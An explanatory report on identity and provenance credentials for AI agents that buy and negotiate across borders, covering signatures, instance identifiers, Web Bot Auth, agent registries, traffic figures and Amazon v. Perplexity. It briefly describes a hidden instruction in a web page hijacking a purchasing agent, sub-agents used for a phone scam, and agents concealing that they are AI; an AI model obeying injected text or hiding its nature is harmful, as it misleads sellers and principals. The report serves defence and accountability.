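# Identity and provenance credentials for AI agents that act across borders

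## Who stands behind an AI agent, and what a credential can prove

An AI agent is software that runs on an AI model and carries out tasks for someone with little or no step-by-step approval. Agents now buy goods, make payments, publish text and negotiate, sometimes with people and companies in other countries who have never dealt with them before. The other party usually sees little more than a series of web requests, which on their own seldom reveal who runs the agent, whom it acts for or how much it may spend. Identity and provenance credentials are meant to supply that information in a form the other party can check. A credential is a digitally signed statement about someone or something, for instance that a certain company runs a certain agent. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), writing after an August workshop of academics, AI companies and regulatory bodies, found many protocols and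 standards under development and judged the whole effort to be at an early stage.

### One purchase and the parties to it

In a hypothetical purchase, a manufacturer in São Paulo uses an AI agent to buy bearings. A company in California runs the agent, which relies on another firm's model. The agent finds a seller in Munich, agrees a price and pays through a payment provider in Singapore. The manufacturer has given the agent a mandate, which is a signed, machine-readable statement of what it may do. This mandate lets the agent spend up to €50,000 per order and €200,000 a month until 31 March 2027.

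The manufacturer is the principal, the party the agent acts for. The Californian company is the operator, because it runs the agent and can stop it. The firm that made the model is a developer, and so is whoever wrote the agent software. The Munich seller is a relying party, because it checks what the agent presents and then acts on it by shipping bearings. The payment provider is also a relying party.

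The operator probably runs many copies of this agent at once for different customers. Each copy is an instance, with its own user, instructions and history. Two instances of the same software can behave quite differently because users give them different instructions, an attacker may hijack one, or one may malfunction (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024, *IDs for AI Systems*).

In practice, the division of roles is often less clear. Large AI companies both develop and operate their own agents. Someone who runs an agent on a home computer is both operator and principal. There can also be a chain of operators, where one company runs a system for a second, which modifies it and offers it to a third.

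### Four questions for the seller

Suppose the agent sends the Munich seller an order for €48,000 of bearings on thirty days' credit, with a technical drawing. The seller wants to know which agent sent the order (identity) and whether that agent may place an order of this size (authority). It also wants to know where the drawing came from and whether anyone has changed it (provenance), and whom it can pursue if the money never arrives (liability). A good answer to one of these questions can leave the others unanswered, which is easy to miss when all four are called "identity".

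Identity and authority need separate proof. The seller might establish beyond doubt that the Californian company's agent sent the order and still not know whether the manufacturer allowed it to spend €48,000. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, makes this point about software in general and adds the converse, that a service can confirm that an agent has authority without learning who granted it. A theatre ticket works that way. Flanagan's concern is privacy, since a person might use an agent to look for a new job and not want their current employer to find out.

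Provenance is separate from both an agent's identity and its permission to act. The drawing could be a genuine, unaltered file from the manufacturer's engineers and still arrive through an agent with no permission to order anything. The usual provenance tools also don't identify an agent by themselves. Chan and colleagues note that watermarks indicate that AI produced a piece of content but contain no information about the particular system.

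Liability is the one question here that a signature can't settle. If the agent orders €60,000 of bearings, the seller can see from the mandate that the order is €10,000 over the limit. Whether the order still binds the manufacturer, or whether the operator has to pay, depends on contracts and national law, and the parties may well disagree about which country's law applies. Credentials can at least preserve the facts a court would need, such as who took part and what authority the agent had. Flanagan thinks this may be the most compelling reason to identify agents.

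Many sales require less information about the buyer. A seller that has already been paid can ship a box of standard bearings without caring much who ordered them. Hadfield and colleagues note that people show identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash, and they argue that the requirements for agents should likewise rise with the stakes.

### How many agents are buying

Agents that carry out tasks in a browser made up only about 1.7% of the AI-driven traffic that the security company HUMAN Security recorded in 2025, according to *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*. The best-known traffic figure comes from *Content Independence Day, one year on*, by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear of Cloudflare, which reported in mid-2026 that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human. The measurement has a broad base, since more than a fifth of the web is behind Cloudflare's network.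 But it is not much use here because it includes every kind of bot, even crawlers that collect training data, which have no mandate and buy nothing.

From that small base, agent traffic grew by more than 7,800%, according to HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026). *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) reports HUMAN Security's monthly figures, which show agent traffic in October 2026 at 2.6 times its September level and roughly eight times its August level. Much of the increase came from Meta's personal agent Muse, which launched in the United States on 8 September and sent 59% of October's agent requests. Most agents were still browsing, with 85% of requests going to product and search pages and 1.9% reaching a checkout.

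Orders placed by agents have also grown steeply from a very small base. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) reports that, across the company's fraud-screening network, agents placed 197 times as many orders from 26 to 30 November, the days around Black Friday and Cyber Monday, as in the 2025 peak season. Their orders averaged $218, compared with $98 for direct purchases. Forter did not publish the number of orders. The payment company Stripe reported $20 million in agent-placed orders from Black Friday to Cyber Monday, according to Landymore's *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (2026). Stripe had processed $40 billion in total over the same shopping days a year earlier, so agents accounted for roughly one dollar in two thousand.

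These are mostly household purchases, and only 4% of agent orders on Forter's network exceeded $1,000, so they are a poor guide to how soon factories will buy bearings this way. How agents check out matters more to the Munich seller. Some use a commerce protocol, in which the store's system offers a checkout built for agents. Others fill in the forms on the store's ordinary web pages as a person would, which leaves the seller knowing less about its customer. The ordinary pages' share of agent orders on Forter's network rose from 15% in the week of 7 September to 80% in the week of 23 November.

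### Names, keys, accounts and CAPTCHAs

Arkose Labs, another security vendor, found that 97.7% of legitimate agent sessions between July and September 2026 included no verified disclosure of identity (reported in Lagonsin, 2026, *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says*). Arkose itself classified the sessions as legitimate, and it sells products that do this. Still, the figure fits what is known about the methods agents now use to disclose identity.

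The simplest way for an agent to identify itself is by name. Every web request can include a user-agent string, a line of text naming the software that sent it, but anyone can write anything there. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a week in October when an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a popular consumer agent. Every visit went to the sign-in page and returned an error, because attackers were testing stolen passwords in bulk. There were about one and a half times as many of these false visits as genuine agent visits counted across five industries that week by Cequence, the security firm behind the data. HUMAN Security's *The CISO's Guide to AI and Agentic Traffic* reports that many requests under the names of ChatGPT, Mistral and Perplexity crawlers came from outside those companies' infrastructure.

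Real agents often don't identify themselves. In September, a telecom carrier began to see a new stream of automated visits that appeared to come from an ordinary desktop browser. Within three weeks, the traffic grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The visitors signed in, completed multi-factor authentication, reviewed bills and put devices in carts. A browser update revealed that they were automated. The carrier's human customers took about two weeks to move to the new version, while this traffic went from almost none to around 98% in about 48 hours, as a centrally managed fleet would. This pattern doesn't show whether a customer had authorized any particular visit.

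API keys do better, within limits. An API key is a secret string that a service issues to a customer, whose software sends it with each request. It works between parties who already know each other. The Munich seller has never issued a key to the São Paulo manufacturer, and would not recognise a key from another supplier. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a figure of 45.6% for organisations that share keys among their own agents. When agents share a key, the service that issued it cannot tell which one is calling. Because the key itself is sent with each request, anyone who copies it can use it.

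A user account separates one customer's activity from another's. But once an agent has the customer's login, the account history looks the same whether the person or the agent acted, as the telecom carrier discovered. A new account is weaker evidence, since the seller knows only what the applicant typed into the form. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, are supposed to detect whether a visitor is a machine. The Munich seller may already know that it is, and wants to know whose machine it is. Chan and colleagues suggest that websites might let agents that show an ID skip the puzzle.

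A few agents have begun to offer stronger credentials. ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a web browser, signs its web requests, according to PPC Land's *AI agent traffic dips in May but blocking rates keep climbing*. ChatGPT Agent placed about 2% of the agent orders that Forter counted in the last week of November.

### How the seller checks a signature

To create digital signatures, the operator's computer first generates a key pair, which consists of a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. In the widely used elliptic-curve schemes, the private key is a random whole number d, and the public key is a point Q = dG, where G is a fixed starting point on a curve that all users share. Computing Q from d takes a fraction of a second, but the scheme's security depends on there being no practical way to compute d from Q.

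To sign an order m, the agent's software runs a signing algorithm on the order and the private key d to produce a signature, s = Sign(d, m). The seller then runs a second algorithm, Verify(Q, m, s), which needs only the public key Q and returns true or false. If somebody changes 400 bearings to 4,000 in transit, the result is false. Unlike an API key, the private key is never sent to the seller, so the seller couldn't forge a signature even after collecting a thousand of them.

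A result of "true" means that whoever signed the order had the private key that matches Q, and that the order has not changed since. An eavesdropper could still record a valid order and send it again the next day. The seller can prevent this by issuing a fresh random number for each order and requiring the agent to sign it together with the order.

The seller still does not know whose key Q is, and the credential provides this information. An organization called the issuer checks whose key it is, then signs a statement such as "public key Q belongs to a purchasing agent that this Californian company operates", with an expiry date. The seller uses the issuer's public key to verify the credential, then uses Q, taken from the credential, to verify the order.

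The seller then needs to know that the issuer's key is genuine. A second issuer may have signed a credential for the first, but the chain has to end at a key that the seller accepts without further proof, called the trust anchor. Web browsers, for example, come with a list of accepted authorities and treat a site's certificate as valid if a chain of signatures leads back to one of them. Each relying party has to choose its anchors or let someone choose for it, and a valid signature does not oblige a seller in Munich to accept an issuer in California or Brazil.

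A credential can also become unreliable before it expires, for example if a thief steals the private key or the manufacturer ends its contract with the operator. The issuer cannot recall copies already in circulation, and its signature on them will still verify. It therefore revokes the credential by publishing a notice of withdrawal, either in a list that relying parties download or through a service that they query. If the seller downloads the list at 9:00, the issuer revokes the credential at 9:10 and the order arrives at 9:20, the seller will accept an order it should have refused. Querying the issuer's service at the moment of sale avoids most of this delay, but it doesn't work when the service is down. Some issuers prefer credentials that last only minutes or hours, so that they rarely need to revoke them.

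Chan and colleagues set out four conditions that are necessary but not sufficient for a party to trust an agent's ID. The ID must arrive unaltered, it must come from its claimed author, it must belong to the instance that presents it, and the party must trust the author. The issuer's signature verifies the first two, and the seller settles the fourth by choosing a trust anchor. The third is harder to verify, because asking for a fresh signature stops an attacker who has only copied the credential but not one who has also stolen the private key.

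An honest agent that has started to misbehave will also pass the check. Agents read web pages and messages as they work, and a hidden instruction in one of them can take over an agent's behaviour without touching its keys. If that happens during the search for bearings and the agent orders ten times too many, Verify still returns true. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. How well it verifies what the agent is also depends on how the operator hands out keys. If all the agent's copies share one key, the seller learns that one of them sent the order, but not which.

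## Choosing what an agent's identifier refers to

An agent's identifier is a unique string that can refer to the software, the service that the Californian company runs, the single copy that placed an order, or only the company that controls the agent. Suppose the Munich seller receives an order for 4,000 bearings when the manufacturer in São Paulo wanted 400. Whether the seller needs to know which copy of the agent sent the order depends on what it wants to do about it.

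An identifier that names the software, such as a product and version number, helps investigators trace a fault that many buyers share. An investigator who finds a bug in how version 3.2 handles quantities can look for other orders from that version and warn the companies that use it. But several unrelated companies may run version 3.2, so the seller can't tell from the name which one to call.

The seller can use an identifier for the deployed service to find the operator. The seller can then complain to the operator or block the service, but blocking it would also shut out every other customer who buys bearings through it. With an identifier for the instance, the seller can refuse orders from only the faulty copy, and the operator can stop that copy and look up its instructions and history. However, instances are numerous and often short-lived, and an identifier for one that has ended is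 of little use unless the operator kept the records.

An identifier for the controller names a company that the seller can bill or sue, and it stays the same when the software is replaced. But if the manufacturer uses twenty purchasing agents, the seller can't tell from this identifier which one went wrong. One credential can carry several of these identifiers, but the choice still matters because a block or a complaint has to apply to one of them.

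### The 2024 framework

In 2024, Chan and colleagues made the first detailed case for identifying instances, an idea that earlier papers had discussed briefly. They compare an AI system's ID to an aircraft's tail number, which refers to one particular Boeing 747 and can also lead to information about other 747s.

In Chan and colleagues' framework, an ID contains an identifier and a set of attributes. The identifier refers to one instance. They suggest the format system_identifier:instance_identifier, in which all instances of a system share the first part and each has its own second part. An attribute is any information that could pertain to the instance. It might describe past behaviour (an earlier incident), properties (test results), context (the instructions the instance is running under) or relationships (the instance that created it). Attributes can also cover more than one instance.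 The Munich seller might learn that forty people have complained about this version of the system, though none about this instance. Chan and colleagues would include the user's identity only where the stakes are high, and perhaps show it only to the authorities.

One way to define an instance is by its initial user and its history of interaction. For a chatbot, an instance is then roughly one chat session. The reason for this definition is that what an instance has already read and done affects what it does next, while another user's session on the same system does not affect it unless the two sessions interact or change something they share, such as a bank account.

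An attacker could break the connection between an ID and its instance in several ways. In tampering, the attacker alters a genuine ID on its way to the seller, perhaps to delete a complaint. An encrypted connection, like those web browsers use, prevents this. In ID spoofing, the attacker writes a false ID and claims the operator issued it. The operator can defend against this by signing its IDs.

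In instance spoofing, the attacker attaches a genuine ID to a different agent. The defence is to tie the ID to particular output. The operator could sign the ID together with a hash of the order, a short string computed from the order's text that changes if the text does. The ID would then fail verification if anyone attached it to another order. Chan and colleagues point to C2PA, a standard for signed records of where content came from, as an existing way to do this.

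An ID can pass all these checks and still contain false information. As of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described the system, so a verified link to that document would have led to an outdated description. Partly because of such uncertainties, Chan and colleagues recommended only limited experiments, in which services would still admit agents without IDs but might restrict how many requests those agents could make.

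Governments and companies have since taken up the idea. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists "traceable identity" among ten principles for managing agents. The principle calls for unique, verifiable identifiers and non-transferable credentials with limited scope and lifetime. The report also describes Chinese national standards under development that provide separate identifiers for an agent's software package and for each instance.

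### One client identifier, many copies

Many online services use OAuth, a protocol that lets a person allow software to use their account without giving it the password. OAuth calls that software a client and gives it a client identifier. *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) describes the case where the client is an agent platform that registers one client identifier and runs many agents under it at the same time. As with a shared API key, the services these agents use can't tell them apart, so a service can't cut off one agent without cutting off the rest.

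The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, discussed this at its 127th meeting, in San Francisco in November 2026. The working group responsible for OAuth held a joint session with another that deals with identities for running software. Flanagan reports that the groups examined the assumptions behind client identifiers, and concedes that people in the field have not always been precise about whether they mean a program or one running copy of it. Flanagan mentions no decision, and cautions against assuming that everyone in a transaction needs such details, for example when an agent hands part of a task to a sub-agent.

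Minutes of the OAuth group's June meeting (IETF, 2026) list 32 drafts in six months on agent identity, delegation and related subjects, and describe the number as overwhelming. *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026), a draft the group has adopted, makes the client identifier a web address where a server can read about a client that has never registered with it. This would suit a seller in Munich and an agent from California that have no previous dealings. By itself, though, the address identifies the client and does not distinguish between its running copies.

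McGuinness's draft, an individual proposal, would add a second identifier for the instance. An "attester", typically the platform's own control system, assigns it. The identifier must be unique among the instances the attester vouches for, stay the same for the instance's lifetime and never pass to another instance. It must also not be derived from a cryptographic key, because platforms replace keys routinely and each replacement would look like a new agent and interrupt the audit trail. The server that issues access cannot check whether the attester follows these rules. If an attester gives one identifier to a whole pool of agents, the original problem returns, and outsiders may not notice.

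### Copies, merges and sub-agents

If the operator saves the purchasing agent's state on Monday evening and reloads it on Tuesday, Chan and colleagues would tentatively keep the old ID, since Monday's incidents may help to explain Tuesday's behaviour. If the operator instead starts five copies from the saved state, each copy needs its own ID with a link to the common ancestor, because the copies can behave differently. If the operator merges two instances, the merged instance gets a new ID with links to both, since the originals may keep running.

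Those links can help enforce spending limits. If each of the five copies orders €48,000 of bearings, every order is within the manufacturer's €50,000 limit, but the total of €240,000 exceeds the €200,000 allowed for the month. A check that totals spending separately for each instance would miss this. To catch it, somebody has to add up the orders across all the copies, either by following the links or by counting against the mandate itself.

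A user can also avoid the links by pasting an old instance's history into a new session, which produces much the same agent without using the operator's reload function. Users can likewise combine the output of two instances on their own computer, where neither operator will see the result. Operators could look for pasted histories by comparing a user's inputs across sessions, but Chan and colleagues think this intrusion may be appropriate only in high-stakes settings.

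Sub-agents raise a similar problem. In a scenario from the 2024 paper, a user tells an agent to run a telephone scam, and the agent creates sub-agents, possibly at several operators, to make the calls. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's ID with the record of the call. The police then follow the links from sub-agent to parent to user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police might identify the user anyway by tracing internet addresses, in which case the IDs would only save time. The links also fail if a sub-agent runs at an operator that issues no IDs, unless the telephone company rejects agents without them.

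McGuinness's draft would build this lineage into access tokens, the temporary passes that software presents to a service. A sub-agent has to present evidence of its own identity to obtain a token, which also names the agent that created the sub-agent. A hijacked agent therefore can't hide by creating sub-agents, because its name stays in every token they obtain this way. The draft leaves any additional rules for chains that cross between companies' platforms to the policies of the companies involved, which is a serious gap for a purchase that involves firms in four countries.

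Bengio and colleagues note that some sub-agents exist too briefly for lasting credentials to be practical. These sub-agents need temporary credentials. Other agents keep working after the user's session ends. For them, the Singapore Consensus asks organisations to decide in advance whether the credentials expire, transfer or require new authorisation.

### A new model overnight

The Californian company moves its purchasing agent to a new model. The agent keeps its instructions, mandate and keys, but it may now handle an ambiguous order differently. Under Chan and colleagues' scheme, a new model means a new system identifier, so the first half of the agent's identifier changes. A fine-tuned model, one trained further for a particular purpose, also gets a new system identifier, with a link to the original's.

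McGuinness keeps the instance identifier and treats the model as an attribute. If the platform changes the agent's main model, the attester must issue fresh evidence before the agent can obtain more tokens, but sending an occasional operation to a backup model doesn't count as a change. Hood (2026), in *AGTP Identifier Chain*, another individual draft, ties the identifier to ownership, so an agent gets a new one when its owner changes. McGuinness's choice seems the most practical for the Munich seller, because a block or complaint against the agent stays in force after an upgrade without anyone following a link.

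Issuing fresh evidence of this kind is called re-attestation. According to the Singapore Consensus, material changes to a model, such as fine-tuning and capability upgrades, should trigger it. The model's developer has to signal the change and supply verifiable information about the model. The agent's developer builds the system that issues credentials. The operator manages those credentials and arranges re-attestation when the agent or its model changes. Cloud platforms tie the credentials to a trusted environment so a thief can't use them elsewhere.

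In the bearings example, the model's developer would notify the Californian company, which would renew the agent's credential before the next order. The report sets no threshold for a "material" change. Rewritten instructions or a new tool could change an agent's purchases as much as fine-tuning does, and operators will probably set different thresholds.

The seller also has to rely on the operator to report the change, because the server issuing tokens can't detect a missed re-attestation, as McGuinness acknowledges. Even if the operator reports the change promptly, a one-hour token issued before it at 23:50 will describe the old model until 00:50, and in some systems the evidence behind a token can last for hours or days.

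### Fingerprints of models and behaviour

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording two fingerprints for each agent, one of its model and one of its behaviour, alongside a cryptographic key and a named owner. A fingerprint might reveal a change that the operator did not report.

The model's fingerprint is a hash of its weights, the numbers that training produces. Changing even one weight changes the hash. But all agents that run the same model have the same hash, so it doesn't distinguish between them. An outsider also can't recompute the hash while the agent is working, because the operator keeps the weights private. The seller would see only the hash that the operator registered, which may not match the model now in use.

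Ramil and colleagues therefore turn to behaviour. Their system measures things like response time and the share of requests an agent refuses, then compares each measurement with a baseline. It raises an alarm if, for any measure a,

|observed(a) − baseline(a)| > τ(a),

where τ(a) is the permitted deviation. In their worked example, an agent normally responds in 200 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 15, and τ is three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds. A response time of 280 milliseconds triggers the alarm, while 230 would not.

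Ramil and colleagues prove that this check detects any model swap that pushes at least one measure past its limit. This follows almost directly from the rule, and they recognise that it doesn't show how many real swaps would do so. An attacker can look for a substitute that stays within every limit. They suggest monitoring more measures, but this also produces more false alarms. With 20 independent, normally distributed measures and limits of three standard deviations, an unchanged agent would trigger an alarm in about 5% of checks. A congested network could also trigger a false alarm.

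The example also relies on 30 days of observations, and the Munich seller has only one order. A large platform could reasonably use behavioural checks to decide which agents to investigate, but they're a poor way to identify an agent. Where the operator has secure hardware, evidence from it about the environment in which the agent runs is more promising, and McGuinness's draft can carry that evidence. Ramil and colleagues left such evidence out of their design to keep the system widely compatible.

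### Whether control matters more

The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), which oversees a worldwide system of company identifiers, holds that knowing who controls an agent and what it may do matters more than a universal agent identity. This view is persuasive for an unpaid invoice, because the seller can't sue an instance, and the manufacturer will still exist after the operator has deleted that instance. The five orders for €48,000 also support this view, since the monthly limit is part of the manufacturer's mandate and applies however many copies of the agent are buying.

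A universal identity would also reduce privacy. McGuinness warns that services can use an instance identifier to link all the requests an agent makes during its lifetime, and recommends limiting that lifetime to a single task or session. Pseudonymous identifiers, which hide the person's name from the service, are another partial remedy.

Knowing who controls an agent is less useful while an incident is under way. Chan and colleagues imagine an agent that malfunctions and starts to spam several online forums. Each forum can cancel the agent's access key, but the agent can move on to other sites. If the forums all report the same ID, the operator can see that one agent is responsible and shut it down. If the reports named only the operator, the operator would have to search through all its agents to find the one responsible.

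Before accepting the €48,000 order, the seller must verify that the agent presenting the mandate is the one the manufacturer authorised, so the mandate also has to identify that agent. The minutes of the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026) record that in June an editor of a draft on agent authentication said the group had to solve identity before it could reason about authorisation. Hood's draft requires every request to carry an agent identifier, to establish what acted, and an owner identifier, to establish who is responsible.

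GLEIF's case is strongest against making agent identifiers universal. McGuinness's instance identifiers need to be unique only among those from one attester, and the seller doesn't have to understand them. The seller can verify the company and the mandate, store the instance identifier with the order, and quote it to the operator if the order for 4,000 bearings turns out to be a mistake. This works only if the operator keeps records and responds to enquiries. Someone who runs an agent at home may do neither. Chan and colleagues suggest that an automated service could issue IDs to such agents, like the one that issues free security certificates to websites, but otherwise leave the question open.

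## Showing who runs the agent

The Californian company can prove that an order came from its agent by signing the web request that carries it. The main method is Web Bot Auth, which Cloudflare proposed in May 2025 and an IETF working group is now developing. It builds on HTTP Message Signatures, an IETF standard for signing parts of a web request. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current version, which became a working group draft on 1 September and is not yet a standard.

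Operators could already publish the IP addresses their agents use, so that sites could check requests against the list. But many operators rent cloud servers, whose addresses belong to the cloud platform and may have a bad reputation from earlier use. Buying a dedicated block of addresses is expensive and takes specialist knowledge.

### Signing a web request

The company first generates a key pair and publishes the public key in a small file, called a key directory, at a fixed location on its website. The private key stays with the agent's software.

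Before the agent sends its order, the software writes a short text, B, that lists the parts of the request it is signing. In the simplest case, these are the seller's domain and the address of the company's key directory. B also contains the time of signing, an expiry time, a label for Web Bot Auth and a hash of the public key, which the seller uses to find the right key. The software computes the signature s = Sign(d, B) with the private key d and sends it in the request's headers, along with the directory's address and the list of what it signed.

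The seller's server downloads the directory over an encrypted connection, finds the public key Q that matches the hash, and rebuilds B from the request it received. If Verify(Q, B, s) returns true, the signature is valid. The server can keep a copy of the directory for later requests.

The server has to remember which address each key came from. If it stored all the keys it had seen in one list, without their addresses, an attacker could publish a key on their own site, sign an order with it and give the Californian company's directory address in the request. The server would find the key in its list and attribute the order to the Californian company. The company could neither notice nor stop this, because the server never consulted the company's directory.

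The expiry time limits how long an attacker can replay a copied request, but Meunier and Major recommend a maximum of 24 hours, which is far too long for an order of bearings. The seller can prevent such replays by requiring a nonce, a random value that the agent signs and doesn't reuse while the signature is valid. The seller records each nonce and refuses a request that repeats one. In an August version of the draft, Meunier and Major told agents to include a nonce and noted that a site has to share its record among all its servers to catch every repeat. A site can instead send the agent its own nonce to sign, but this requires an extra exchange of messages. The September version adds no rules on nonces to those in the underlying standard, so an agent can comply without using one.

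A seller should also check what the agent signed. The simplest signature covers the seller's domain but not the order. Anyone who obtains the signature before it expires could attach it to a different order at the same shop, such as one for 4,000 bearings instead of 400, and it would still verify. The agent can prevent this by including a hash of the order in the signed text. Meunier and Major don't require the hash, because most automated requests only fetch a page and computing it would slow down agents that send large files. Omitting the hash is reasonable for a crawler, but a shop that takes orders from agents should require both the hash and a nonce.

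Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke a key. If a thief copies the private key, the company can only delete the matching public key from its directory and publish a new one. A seller that keeps its copy of the directory for a day, as in the draft's example, could accept the thief's signatures for up to 24 hours after the deletion. If the directory is offline, sellers keep their stored copies, because otherwise one outage would disable the company's agents everywhere.

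Sites recognise the directory's address rather than the key, so the company can replace its keys without losing its reputation. The address usually stands for a whole service, so every copy of the purchasing agent will look the same to the seller. An operator that wants sites to tell two agents apart needs a separate key and directory for each.

### From a web address to a company

A valid signature proves that someone with a key from a particular web address signed the request. Meunier and Major state that the signature does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request.

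When the key directory is at the standard location on a domain, whoever controls the domain vouches for the keys. This is good evidence of who runs the agent if the Munich seller has dealt with that domain for years. An unfamiliar domain is much weaker evidence, because anyone can register one for a few euros, often without making their identity public, and can choose a domain name that resembles a well-known company's. An operator that has ruined its reputation under one domain can start again under another, and the protocol is not designed to prevent this.

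Websites also have certificates, which browsers check before they open an encrypted connection. A certificate authority issues the most common kind after an automatic check that the applicant controls the domain, so the certificate doesn't identify the company. For more expensive kinds, the authority also checks business records and includes the company's legal name and country.

Even an accurate certificate can mislead people about which company they are dealing with. In 2017, the security researcher Ian Carroll incorporated a company called Stripe, Inc in Kentucky and obtained an extended validation certificate, the most thoroughly checked kind, in that name. Some browsers showed only the name and "US", as they would have for the payment company Stripe. A legal name therefore needs a registration number or another company identifier alongside it. A certificate for the right company also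 doesn't prove that the company runs the agent, because it may own the domain while a contractor runs the agent.

### Registries of agents

Payment companies have begun to vet agents. Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. Agents sign their requests much as they do in Web Bot Auth, but Visa also keeps a registry of agents it has approved. VentureBeat reports that the merchant, or the company that delivers its web pages, checks the signature against that registry. The merchant can then rely on Visa's approval as well as the operator's own claims about the agent.

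With Visa's protocol, the agent also indicates whether it wants product details or intends to buy. It can show whether the customer already has an account with the merchant and include payment data for the checkout. According to Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce*, Mastercard's Agent Pay uses Web Bot Auth too, and the companies wanted to make every request impossible to replay, which is stricter than Meunier and Major's minimum. American Express also plans to use Web Bot Auth, according to Digital Transactions.

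Visa's approval of the agent would be most useful for an ordinary card purchase. If the Munich seller ships €48,000 of bearings on thirty days' credit, it mainly needs to know whether the manufacturer authorised the order and will pay the invoice. Visa's approval doesn't establish either.

The Agent Name Service, which Huang, Narajala and colleagues proposed in 2025, gives each agent a name that others can look up. They modelled it on the domain name system, which lets a browser find a website from its name. Each name includes the agent's provider, function and version. A registration authority checks the applicant, and a certificate ties the name to the agent's public key. Anyone who looks up the name receives the agent's network address in a signed reply. The domain registrar GoDaddy has built a version that links agents' names to domains.

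This would let the seller find an agent before dealing with it, or look up one that has just sent an order. Web Bot Auth only lets the seller look up an agent after it sends a request, because the request is where the seller learns the directory's address. But the name is only as reliable as the authority's check. If the authority confirms only that the applicant controls a domain, the seller still doesn't know which company it is dealing with.

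### What a register of operators would need

An operator of record is the operator named in a credential or register as the one to contact and hold to account. For the Munich seller, the entry would have to include the operator's legal name, its country and its number in the national company register. With these, the seller can find the right company and get a first idea of which courts might hear a claim. In many countries, the registrar can check all three against public records.

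The entry also needs a contact who responds quickly. If the agent starts sending an order every minute on a Saturday night, an address that no one checks until Monday is of little use. A registrar could send test messages at odd hours and publish how long each operator took to reply.

Establishing who can stop the agent is harder. In the bearings purchase, the Californian company can shut the agent down, the manufacturer can cancel its mandate, and the model's developer may be able to cut off access to the model. A reseller that has only put its brand on the agent may be able to do none of these. If the register named the reseller, the seller's complaint would go to a real company that could only forward it. The registrar could test this power by asking the applicant to halt a trial copy of the agent within a set time.

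Finally, the register would have to link each operator to its keys and keep old entries. If the agent changes hands in January, a seller with an unpaid invoice from December needs to know who ran it in December.

The IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) proposes a more modest measure, a file in which operators describe their agent, including its identity, purpose, keys and how many requests sites should expect. A June revision reuses the fields from OAuth client registration. Cards like these would make it easier to find out what an operator says about itself, but a register would still need somebody to check them because operators write the cards themselves.

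### How many agents identify themselves

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which Staufer, Feng and colleagues published in February 2026, covers 30 prominent agents, including chat assistants, browser agents and business tools. The researchers used public documents and correspondence with developers. For 21 of the 30, they found no documentation that the agent discloses by default that it is an AI. Seven published a stable user-agent string and their IP addresses so that sites could verify them. Six used user-agent strings like an ordinary Chrome browser's and connected from users' own or residential IP addresses.

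Some of the 21 may disclose what they are without documenting it, so the number that don't disclose may be lower. The index also gives every product equal weight, however many people use it. Arkose's newer figure of 97.7% without verified disclosure is a share of sessions, so a few popular agents can determine most of the result. Comparing the two figures therefore doesn't show whether disclosure is becoming more or less common.

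Meta's Muse sends so much of the agent traffic that it alone could now change the session figures considerably. Amazon says Muse does not identify itself while browsing (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*).

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon has been in court since November 2025 over a shopping agent that didn't identify itself as an agent. The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can shop for its user. The assistant takes screenshots of what the user sees and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to click. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon, so an order placed by the assistant looks much like one placed by a person.

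Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves, for instance through a user-agent string, and to stay on the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Before Perplexity released its assistant, Comet, Amazon told the company that its agents would not have permission to use the store. Ropes & Gray (2026) report that Perplexity declined to send a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon sued, alleging that Perplexity had disguised Comet as a human user. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a competing product, according to Jones Day (2026).

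Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and on a similar Californian law. The Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation, and the dispute was partly about whose permission counts. In March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney found strong evidence that Comet entered customers' accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's, according to Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. Chesney ordered Perplexity to stop this access while the case continued.

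The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, lifted that order on 4 August. The judges reasoned that the law applies to a person who accesses a computer, and that the assistant is a tool. In their view, the user was the one who accessed Amazon's computers, since Perplexity's servers never contacted them. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for using an AI browser. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but it left the decision in place on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

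The ruling gives agents no general right to shop anonymously. The judges wrote that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". The result might be different if the AI company's servers contacted the shop directly. The judges also left Amazon free to enforce its terms as a contract. Ropes & Gray point to an earlier case in which LinkedIn failed to stop the data company hiQ under the same anti-hacking law, but then won on its user agreement. That case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction.

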